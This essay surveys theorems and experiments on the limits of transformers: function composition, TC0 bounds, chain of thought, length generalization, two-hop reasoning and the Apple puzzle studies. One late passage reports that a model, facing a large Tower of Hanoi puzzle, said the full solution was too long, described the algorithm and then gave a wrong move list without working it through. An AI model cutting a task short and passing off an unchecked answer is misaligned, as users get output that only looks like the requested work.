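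To explain the left-hand side, Peng and colleagues imagine three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to produce f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send Xavier messages but cannot talk to each other. Grace can just send g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't tell which value of f Xavier will need and has to send them all. If her message is shorter than n log₂ n bits, at least two functions lead to the same message, and Xavier sometimes can't tell which one Faye has.

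The sentences about professions play Faye's role. An attention head outputs a weighted average over the tokens, and each token's weight depends only on that token and the token where the answer has to appear ("John"). The layer has not yet computed who John's mother is, so the head cannot pick out her profession. The profession sentences contribute only d sums to the average's numerator and one to its denominator, at p bits each, which comes to H(d + 1)p bits over H heads.

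For an illustrative layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the capacity is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. With 1,000 people, n log₂ n is just under 10,000 bits, so the theorem does not apply. It starts to apply at about 14,350 people, when the prompt contains about 28,700 sentences. For a smaller layer, with 8 heads and 64 numbers per head, the threshold is about 855 people.

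Just past the threshold, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is very small. The chance of a wrong answer on a random question about random functions is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. With 28,700 people, the bound for the illustrative layer is 18 per cent. The bound never exceeds one third, however large n becomes, though the actual error rate may be much higher.

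Peng and colleagues also collected examples of deployed models failing at such questions with far fewer people. These failures may be real, but the theorem can't explain them, because the inequality is false for small n. The theorem also doesn't apply to networks with more than one layer, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. In a two-layer network, the first layer can bring the name of John's mother to the position where the answer has to appear, and the second can then look up her profession.

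### More layers

Peng suspected that deeper networks have the same weakness, and later helped to prove a version of this. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, considered a chain of L functions, in which each takes the previous result and part of the question as its input. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot compute the chain if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

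where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. The proof needs no unproven conjecture, but it does assume that each token can draw only on earlier tokens, as in all the well-known chatbots.

The exponent shrinks extremely fast as layers are added. For two layers the size of the illustrative one, the inequality holds only if the prompt is at least 196,608²⁵⁶ tokens long, a number with more than 1,300 digits. No computer could store such a prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out any task that a real two-layer network of that size might be given.

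The result is more useful for its comparison between depths. Chen and colleagues point out that a very small network can compute the chain if it has L + 1 layers, or if it has a single layer and writes L intermediate steps. A critic could reasonably conclude that any fixed number of layers limits how many lookups a network can chain in one forward pass, but not that transformers cannot compose functions.

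Such limits can matter little in practice. According to Peng and colleagues, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot tell whether a text contains an even number of some symbol, or whether its brackets balance. Other researchers then produced transformers that do both reliably at every practical length. Hahn's proof was correct, but the limit it established affects only unrealistically long inputs.

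### What fits into one forward pass

Circuit theory gives a more general limit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, or in another version if at most k are, for some fixed k. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that networks of these gates can solve with a fixed depth, where depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. As the problem size n grows, the number of gates may grow too, but only as a polynomial such as n² or n³.

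*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass is in TC⁰, if its numbers have on the order of log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. Roughly, a transformer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer input adds work to each stage but doesn't add stages. This parallelism makes transformers practical to train at a large scale, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture with the same advantage will have a similar limit.

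Many problems seem to require a number of successive steps that grows with the input. One example is deciding whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent. A forward pass cannot solve this problem for inputs of every size if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers as evidence about such conjectures. If a transformer learned a problem thought to be outside TC⁰ and generalized perfectly to harder cases, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC⁰.

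The bound also doesn't rule out long multiplication, which is in TC⁰ because threshold circuits can add up a long column of numbers in a fixed number of stages. A related theorem by Peng and colleagues is about evaluating any circuit given in the prompt, which is a harder problem than multiplying. They suggest that it explains much of why models multiply badly, since multiplication is a case of evaluating an arithmetic circuit. But a critic who wants to show that one forward pass can't multiply 20-digit numbers will need a different argument.

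The bound applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so it doesn't rule out a network solving small instances of hard problems. As Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, it also doesn't cover networks that read their own earlier output, which every chatbot does when it writes out its reasoning.

### What a chain of thought adds

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can compute anything a circuit of T gates can compute if it is allowed T intermediate steps. This holds even when many gates depend on the results of others, because the transformer can write down the value of one gate and read it on the next pass to work out another. The embedding (the list of numbers that represents each token) has to grow slightly with the length of the text, but the numerical precision can stay fixed.

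The number of steps makes a large difference. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the two researchers behind the TC⁰ bound showed that a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. A polynomial number gives exactly the class P. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, then proved that there is no point at which further steps stop helping. Write CoT(r) for the problems that transformers can solve in a number of steps of order r(n), where r(n) is at least n. For any reasonable function r and any ε > 0, however small,

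CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

The symbol means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. The proof starts from the ability of a transformer and a conventional computer to simulate each other without too much delay. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that conventional computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so the same must be true, at least roughly, of transformers with more steps. Le and colleagues make this result more precise by padding the inputs with dummy symbols.

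A theorem could in principle support a claim that includes a token limit, as the claim about 20-digit multiplication did. For any token limit that grows polynomially with the input, there is some problem that a model can't solve within it. But this is equally true of every computer with a time limit, so it can't be the special weakness that critics of language models have in mind. Peng and colleagues also proved that a single layer needs more written steps to follow long chains of functions as the functions' domain grows. This result, too, limits what the model can do in few steps but allows it to succeed with more.

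Theorems about what transformers can compute also rest on assumptions that need checking. The idealized transformer in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), accepts inputs of any length, while a real one has a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. A proof that transformers can carry out any computation, given enough steps, therefore doesn't show that a particular chatbot can finish a particular computation within that limit.

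### What training finds

All these theorems concern what a network can express, that is, whether some setting of its internal numbers would solve the problem. Training might never find that setting. Even a setting that works on the training problems may fail on longer ones or make occasional mistakes.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of one part of this problem. It considers a learner that chooses a simple transformer consistent with all the training examples up to some length, and examines whether that transformer also works on longer inputs. If such a learner can master a task at every length, then someone who has read the first half of a 2N-token input can pass on everything needed to process the second half in a message of order log N bits. Checking whether the second half repeats the first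 requires a far longer message, so such a learner cannot master that task at every length. A transformer can be built to do the check at any one length, but it must get bigger or more precise as the inputs get longer.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) extended this theory to chains of thought in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They assume a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking each token's position. Under these conditions, the theory guarantees that a chain of thought will generalize to longer instances of a problem only if that problem is in TC⁰. The extra power that a chain of thought gives in principle disappears when the model must also learn to use it from shorter examples.

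They trace the difficulty to how a model has to keep records in its chain of thought. Suppose a model simulates a computer by writing down each change to the computer's memory. To take the next step, it has to find the entries for one memory cell among many similar ones and work out which is the latest. Transformers do not learn to do either in a way that generalizes to longer texts.

Their remedy gives each cell a unique label, called a signpost token, and has the model record changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now hold 1. The model can therefore work out the current value by counting the changes, without finding the last one. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with unlimited signposts, their idealized learner can learn to simulate any computer program at any length. The chain of thought grows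 only in proportion to the size of the input and the program's running time. No real model has unlimited signposts, but one with a maximum length of N tokens needs only N/2.

The researchers tested the idea on small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on problems of up to 30 symbols. On the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, recording changes let the models generalize to strings twice as long, whereas an ordinary chain of thought failed. Signposts helped the models track five objects through a series of swaps, up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes helped further. The published curves come from the three best runs for each method, chosen partly by performance on problems longer than those in training. They are therefore better evidence of what training can achieve than of its usual result.

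Three larger models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, also generally did better when the worked examples in the prompt used numbers as markers. The format of the chain of thought may therefore be partly responsible when a model's accuracy collapses on long problems, which makes the collapse weaker evidence that the model lacks competence.

The negative theorem is hard to refute by experiment, even for the idealized learner, because it implies that generalization will eventually fail for problems outside TC⁰ but doesn't give the length at which this will happen. A model that succeeded at ten times its training length would still be consistent with it. For real models, Kraus and colleagues leave open how ordinary training could achieve reliable generalization, and they admit that finding a suitable record of changes can be tricky for problems less tidy than a computer simulation.

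### A rule that interpolation gets wrong

Some critics make the broader claim about learning that transformers can only interpolate, meaning that they predict each new case from its similarity to training examples and cannot work out a rule that those examples don't directly display. To avoid the problem of unsearchable training data, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses a task in which similarity leads to the wrong answer.

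The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change together at every time step. Under the rule called Rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s occur among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The rule therefore has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by removing every position where that pattern occurred from the training score. If the hidden pattern is 111, the entries are:

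| Pattern | Cells that differ from 111 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 1 (hidden) |
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

The three most similar patterns all have the wrong value, 0. Suppose each visible pattern votes for its own value with weight w₁, w₂ or w₃, depending on how many cells differ, and closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. The vote is then 3w₂ for 1 and 3w₁ + w₃ for 0. Since w₁ is at least as large as w₂, the correct value, 1, can never win. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods, and those methods scored 0 per cent on the hidden entry.

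A transformer can do better because a wrong value at a hidden position leads to errors at visible positions one time step later. In principle, two steps contain enough information to determine the hidden entry. Gray's two-layer networks predicted four steps in a row and passed their predictions forward as probabilities, so that training could trace a later error back to the earlier guess that caused it.

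After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded (reached at least 70 per cent accuracy at the hidden positions), and all eight came from two of the patterns. Gray then trained networks on the other six patterns for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Every run succeeded for four of these patterns, while three out of ten succeeded for one of the remaining patterns and four out of ten for the other. The best networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. Gray also proved that a single transformer block can express any rule of this kind. Networks can therefore learn such rules through training, but whether they do depends heavily on the pattern, the length of training and luck.

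In a second experiment, Gray trained small transformers the way developers ordinarily train language models, one token after another, instead of passing probabilities forward. The task was to chain two operations on whole numbers. Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and the network saw 48 of them. On the missing pair, it was right 41.8 per cent of the time, averaged over all 49 choices of that pair. The best interpolation method averaged 4.3 per cent. This is a small case of compositional reasoning, because the network had seen both operations in other pairs. But it wasn't very reliable, and here there is no proof that interpolation must fail. A simple program that worked out a table for each operation from the same examples, and then tried every pair, was almost always right on the seven pairs for which Gray gives its score.

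Gray describes the work as a "proof of possibility, not performance" and warns against extrapolating directly from these tiny networks to large language models. The result still refutes the claim that no transformer trained by gradient descent can learn a rule entry when similarity to the labelled examples favours the wrong answer. It also refutes any argument that large models must fail because of such a universal limit.

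A critic could reply that the network must have formed an internal representation in which 111 was similar to the right patterns, and then interpolated. Gray answers that one can always design such a representation, but only by already knowing the missing value. If "interpolation" includes working out that value, the claim that transformers only interpolate no longer rules anything out.

The result is compatible with weaker claims. Marcus argues that neural networks tend to fail outside the range of their training data, and a few successful networks cannot refute a claim about a tendency. Large models trained on ordinary text may seldom infer rules in this way, or may do so only when the text contains unusually clear evidence. The experiment is also no evidence against the TC⁰ bound, because a threshold circuit can easily compute whether three cells contain an odd number of 1s. It provides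 no evidence about faithfulness either, because the automaton networks gave no explanations.

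## Testing compositional reasoning

Gray knew that the small networks had never been trained on the missing pair of operations, because Gray had removed it from their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for ChatGPT. Anyone who tests compositional reasoning in a large model has to show that the model can reliably do each part and that it was never trained on the combination. Most arguments about the results concern one of these two conditions.

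### Systematicity and productivity

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are not plausible models of the mind because they lack systematicity, the ability to use a known part in any combination the rules allow. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) gives the example of a child who has learned to skip and can then understand "skip backwards" and "skip around a cone twice". Productivity is the related ability to handle combinations longer or more deeply nested than any met before.

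A model can pass a test on new problems of familiar sizes and fail a test on larger ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on multiplication. It solved nearly all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did far worse on larger ones. A critic who says that models "cannot compose" should therefore say which of these two abilities is missing.

Earlier writers had credited people with systematicity mostly on the basis of thought experiments. Lake and Baroni began by testing people directly. They showed 25 participants 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with the row of coloured circles it stood for. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation on neighbouring words. The participants then had to work out the meanings of ten new instructions. They followed the rules exactly in 80.7 per cent of cases, and in 72.5 per cent when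 the answer was longer than any they had seen, so a criterion that demands perfect systematicity would exclude most people.

The researchers then trained a standard transformer on a long series of similar exercises. The rules changed with each exercise, so the network had to work them out from the examples supplied. On the exercise that people had done, its sampled answers followed the rules 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent for the longer outputs. When the researchers always took its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. These figures come from the most systematic of ten runs. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because the researchers had put such mistakes into its training at about the human rate.

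This refutes the claim that a standard neural network cannot be systematic. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result for combinations of colours and animals that the examples had left out. But both networks had training designed to teach composition, while ordinary language models learn mostly from whatever text their developers can collect. Lake and Baroni also report error rates below 1 per cent on the tasks in two standard benchmarks that involve new words and new combinations of words. Those tasks do not involve new sentence structures, so the low error rates are no evidence of how well the network handles them.

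### The compositionality gap

Ordinary language models have to combine facts they learned from text. The answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon the bridge because he links the two facts.

A model may get a two-hop question wrong only because it doesn't know one of the facts. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022 to exclude these cases. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports the gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single questions correctly.

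Suppose a tester asks 100 two-hop questions, and the model knows both facts for 60 of them. If it answers 33 of those 60 correctly, it fails on 27, so the gap is 27/60, or 45 per cent. The other 40 questions don't count towards the gap. But if the model gets five of them right, the tester should be suspicious, because the model reached those answers without knowing at least one of the facts they depend on.

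Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four kinds of question, such as asking for the capital of the country where a park is located. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72 per cent for the smallest model to 39 per cent for the largest, but it did not improve between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41 per cent without reasoning and 31 per cent with it.

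The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so those comparisons change the system boundary as well as the model. The remaining gap is still some evidence against the view that a chain of thought solves the problem completely.

### Remembered links

A model may answer correctly without combining any facts. Many pages about *Imagine* mention Yoko Ono, so a model could associate the song with her directly and never use the fact that Lennon performed it. The compositionality gap excludes failures caused by missing knowledge, but it still counts answers recalled this way as successes.

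Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate step inside a small Llama model using the logit lens, which translates a network's internal state at each layer into words. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name hardly ever appeared, even when the model got the year right. The model was only slightly more likely to do well on tasks where the intermediate step showed up more clearly. The lens can miss information that a network stores in some other form, but a second method and an experiment that altered the internal states gave similar results.

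Inventing the facts is a cleaner way to exclude remembered links. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on all the single facts. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), to give the models practice at combining facts. The models then had to answer the same kind of question about the other 243 chains, which they had seen only as single facts.

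The models had learned the individual facts, and they did well on questions that combined them when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, a failure that became known as the two-hop curse.

The order in which the network stores the facts does not seem to explain the failure. To answer in a single forward pass, the model has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If the facts were scattered evenly across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have scored around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also trained different layers of Llama 3 8B on each kind of fact to force the right order, and the model still failed.

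They then made the task a little less artificial. Llama 3 8B scored above zero when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In the most informative version, only one fact was invented. For example, the researchers trained the model on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model had to recall Scala's creator from its earlier training. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly without writing anything first. Since it could recall the real fact only about 65 per cent of the time, it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs that it could have combined.

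No training text could have linked the fictional person to the creator of Scala. Some of the other invented facts are easier to guess. One example gives Finland as the birthplace of a Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname. The experiment refutes the claim that no language model can combine two separately learned facts without writing out the step between them, but it is not evidence that models do this reliably.

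### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

It is unclear why a model fails with two invented facts but partly succeeds with one. The function-composition bound can't explain the difference, because two layers are enough in principle to follow two links, and these models have dozens of layers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts, so that they knew everything it had ever seen. It learned every fact separately, but only some of the facts also appeared inside two-hop training questions. Call these the practised facts. The researchers then tested new two-hop questions of four kinds:

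| Fact needed first | Fact needed second | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |

Their explanation is that the lower and upper layers do different jobs. When the network answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers must look up a fact about it. The upper layers learn to do this only for facts that appeared as the second hop during training.

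The pattern fits the results of Balesni and colleagues fairly well. In the test their models failed, no combined question in training used either of the invented facts. In the test with Scala, the second fact needed was real, and ordinary text probably contains many sentences that use such facts as a second step.

Zhang and colleagues also fixed the small network's failure by building a looped version, in which the input passes twice through the same four layers. The second look-up then happens in layers that have already learned to do look-ups, and the network succeeded on all four kinds of question. So the claim that a transformer cannot combine facts it learned only separately was true of the ordinary network after ordinary training, but not of the looped one.

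Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, blames fine-tuning, the extra training researchers use to teach a finished model new facts. Shi changed facts that three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had already learned. For example, Shi taught them that a person was now a citizen of Japan, then asked who was head of state of that person's country. A model relying on a remembered link between the person and an answer would wrongly name the head of state of the old country.

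After fine-tuning, the models recalled the changed facts at least 97 per cent of the time but answered only about 30 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with a little over half when they used their original knowledge. Shi then took a model's internal state from reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted it where the model was processing the words "the country of citizenship of" that person. For one of the models, Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. The model could do the second look-up, but fine-tuning had taught it to say "Japan" without giving it an internal representation of Japan that it could use in that look-up.

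Shi also devised a training method that brings the two internal states together. After this training, the three models answered between 62 and 71 per cent of the questions correctly, more than they had with their own knowledge. This is good evidence that the two-hop curse came largely from how researchers had added the facts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the method supplies the bridge in the form that the second look-up requires.

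These experiments expose an auxiliary assumption in every test of composition. Testers normally conclude that a model knows the component facts if it answers correctly when asked for each one separately, but the model may only be able to repeat those facts, not combine them. Lakatos would have approved of Shi's reply to a failed test, because Shi identified the faulty assumption and correctly predicted that repairing it would restore performance.

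In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), however, none of the researchers' models reliably beat guessing on a test that requires no stored facts. The prompt lists the birth years of three people, introduces three more by saying whose birth year each one shares, and asks when one of the newcomers was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent. Even models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text did not reliably beat that score, and neither changes to the architecture nor different wordings made them reliable. Balesni and colleagues had found some success with facts in the prompt, but they used a finished commercial model of similar size that had been trained on much more text. A claim about two-hop reasoning at 8 billion parameters therefore needs to specify the training too.

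### "Faith and Fate"

Long multiplication and logic puzzles require many more steps than two-hop questions, and the steps build on earlier results. Dziri and colleagues made the best-known attempt to show that transformers do not really compose these steps.

They represented each problem as a computation graph, a diagram with a node for every intermediate value and arrows from each value to the results that depend on it. To multiply 7 by 49, one finds 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, finds 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The longest path through this graph has four steps: the 63, the carried 6, the 34 and the 343. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider, so researchers can use its depth and width to measure difficulty independently of any model.

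GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero on larger problems. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and separately on problems with every step written out. In both cases it was nearly perfect on problems with computation graphs like those in training, and failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs. They also trained it for much longer, at a cost of $90,000, to see whether the ability would appear late, but it did not.

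Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of a new graph to pieces that they have seen before, instead of learning the procedure. They offered two main kinds of evidence:

- The partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared in training more often when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong.
- When GPT-3 wrote out its steps for products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82.3 per cent of its correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the steps.

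The frequencies are only suggestive. Easy problems contain small calculations, which turn up often in any training set, so a model that had learned the procedure imperfectly would show the same correlation, as would a schoolchild. The figure of 82.3 per cent is stronger evidence, since a correct answer after incorrect steps can't have come from following those steps. But it covers only the few large problems that GPT-3 got right, and may not hold for the smaller ones that it nearly always solved.

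*Faith and Fate* also overstates its results in claiming that step-by-step solutions cannot overcome the problem. The model was trained on only one way of writing out the steps, and the paper's list of limitations acknowledges that another might work better. Kraus and colleagues later found that small transformers could handle longer problems when they recorded their intermediate steps differently. *Faith and Fate* remains good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn to multiply from those examples, but it covers only models from 2023 or earlier, a narrower subject than the "Limits of Transformers" in its title.

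### The cost of learning to combine

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) asked how many examples of a whole task a network needs if it gets enough examples to learn all the parts.

One task uses a list of short strings of letters. The last two letters of one string match the first two of another, and the network has to follow these matches from string to string, each time writing down the string to the right of the one it reaches. The subtasks were copying a list, copying it backwards, and following the matches. Researchers trained a network with 150 million parameters from scratch on the subtasks and the full task together, checked that it had mastered each subtask, and distinguished the possible outcomes by how many examples the full task needed. A network that reuses what it knows should need fewer examples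 for the full task than for the hardest subtask, or at least fewer than for all the subtasks combined.

The network needed about ten times as many training examples to learn the whole task as to learn all the parts together. Training on the parts alongside the whole task gave it no significant advantage over a network trained only on the whole task. Three other tasks, including multiplication, produced similar results. When the researchers gave a simple search program the parts as ready-made operations, it learned the whole task from a single example, though the comparison favors the program because it did not have to find the parts inside itself.

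This criterion is about as clear as any the subject offers, because the experiment checked the parts, used known training data and set numerical thresholds. The network eventually learned the combined task with perfect accuracy, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a transformer trained this way does not reuse parts to learn from fewer examples. A network that learned the combined task from fewer examples than the parts had required would refute that claim.

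### Claims that are wrong only in combination

Most current models were trained on far more text than any of these networks, and people use them to judge evidence rather than to follow links between strings. Suppose a medical report says that a drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points in group A and 5 in group B, and says elsewhere that group A took the smaller dose. Someone claims that the drug lowered blood pressure in both groups, and more so at the higher dose. The most noticeable part of the claim, that blood pressure fell in both groups, is true. The part about dose is false, but the reader has to combine the report's two statements to see that.

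Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built about 200 claims like this from each of three existing benchmarks, which cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. A false claim in the original benchmarks usually contains one obvious error, such as a changed number, so a model can reject it without combining anything. All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the original ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 87.3 to 60.6 per cent. GPT-5.4, the best overall, fell by 2 to 5.4 points depending on the benchmark, and the smallest fall is within the 3 points the researchers allow for chance.

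Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the relevant facts. This made no consistent difference, so the models had apparently not overlooked any of them. Telling the models how the facts fit together did help, and for clinical trials and tables they came close to perfect when they also received the conclusions. Liu and colleagues infer that combining the facts is the bottleneck. This seems right up to a point, but a statement of how the facts fit together is part of the answer, and it would help anybody.

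When the researchers told Gemini to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. This made it behave more like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had looked better at spotting the new false claims but accepted barely half of the true claims about charts. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from how readily each accepts claims. A model that rejected everything would score 100 per cent on false claims, so a test of this kind must also set a minimum score on true ones.

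### A refutation criterion for compositional reasoning

A critic who wanted to make the claim about two-hop reasoning refutable could write:

> No language model released before 2027 can correctly answer at least 90 per cent of 1,000 two-hop questions without tools or intermediate text. Each question combines two facts, at least one of which the testers invented, and the model correctly answers a separate question about each fact.

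The testers should also ask every question a second time and let the model write out the intermediate step. If it still fails, something is wrong with the facts or the wording, and its failure to answer directly is weak evidence about compositional reasoning. The testers also need to say how they will teach the invented facts, because Shi found that the choice of teaching method can more than double the score.

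The 90 per cent figure applies to a claim about reliability. A much lower score would refute the claim that models cannot combine facts at all. If the answers are spread evenly over 20 possibilities, a model that guessed would get about 50 of the 1,000 questions right, so 80 correct answers would be very hard to explain by luck.

The half-invented test by Balesni and colleagues comes close to meeting the conditions, and the 20 per cent score refutes the stronger claim that models can't reason compositionally at all. Shi's results also refute it, with higher scores. Neither study reports a score as high as 90 per cent, so the claim that models can't do this reliably stands for the models tested, all small by current standards. Lake and Baroni's network meets similar conditions for new words in an invented language, but this result refutes only a claim about what the architecture can learn.

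The scores that Khandelwal and Pavlick report for GPT-4o and o4-mini meet the condition about parts but not the one about novelty. Showing that a combination of real facts is new requires searching the training data, which outsiders cannot do, as Mossel complained. Even with access, a search for the exact words would miss paraphrases and translations, and Balesni and colleagues describe filtering documents on this scale as notoriously difficult. OLMo 2 is one of the few models for which an outsider could try, because its developer releases its training data.

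When a model's training data is secret, tests that use real facts favor the claim that language models lack compositional reasoning. If a model fails to combine two facts it knows, the failure supports the claim whether or not the combination was in the training data, but a critic can always suggest that a success came from having seen the answer. Evidence for the claim can therefore accumulate while evidence against it remains open to dispute, which makes the claim look stronger than it is.

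Tests that use invented facts don't require a company to publish anything, so researchers can run them on closed models too. Balesni and colleagues taught GPT-4o their fully invented chains through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They ran the more favourable test, which combines one invented fact with one real one, only on Llama 3 8B.

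## Algorithmic execution judged by outputs

A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 steps, compared with two for a two-hop question. One short rule determines every step, so the puzzle tests whether a model can keep applying a rule it knows.

On the behavioural reading, a system carries out an algorithm if the steps it writes and the answers it gives are correct, and stay correct as the problems get larger. The advantage is that a simple program can check the outputs without anyone looking inside the network. But people can still disagree about whether a particular failure is an occasional slip or comes from the lack of any procedure.

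### The Apple puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues wanted puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and the river puzzle, they used Checker Jumping and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other across one empty space and have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given pattern, moving one top block at a time.

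A simulator checked every move. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move failed the whole attempt. The group mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and compared them with versions that do not reason at length. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as their reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles but none with nine. Models mostly failed the river puzzle from three pairs upwards, although three pairs need only 11 crossings. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, its chain of thought got shorter, even though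 it had plenty of tokens left.

The most direct test of algorithmic execution was a variation in which the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm for moving n disks is to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than inventing one.

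Supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm may not have helped because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they got the same result for Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But their Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search that tries each possible move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it faithfully might have to explore many dead ends to find a 24-move solution. Only the Hanoi pseudocode leads directly from each move to the next, and the familiarity objection applies to it.

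### The replies

Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move. At that rate, the list of moves for twelve disks takes 40,950 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but the list for thirteen takes 81,910. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the sizes above twelve. The limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, though, because that list needs only about 2,550 tokens.

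The collapse comes well before the output limit, as Lawsen conceded after correcting a calculation in an earlier draft of the comment. That draft seemed to explain the collapse by assuming that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after every move, which would exhaust the limit at seven disks. Readers pointed out that models do not work like this.

He still maintains that the models stop by choice. In a replication he cites, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Another researcher reran the test and found that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full solution needed too many tokens, describe the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong list without working through it. This would explain why the chains of thought got shorter. Shojaee and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong format, which should have removed outright refusals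 but not carelessly written lists.

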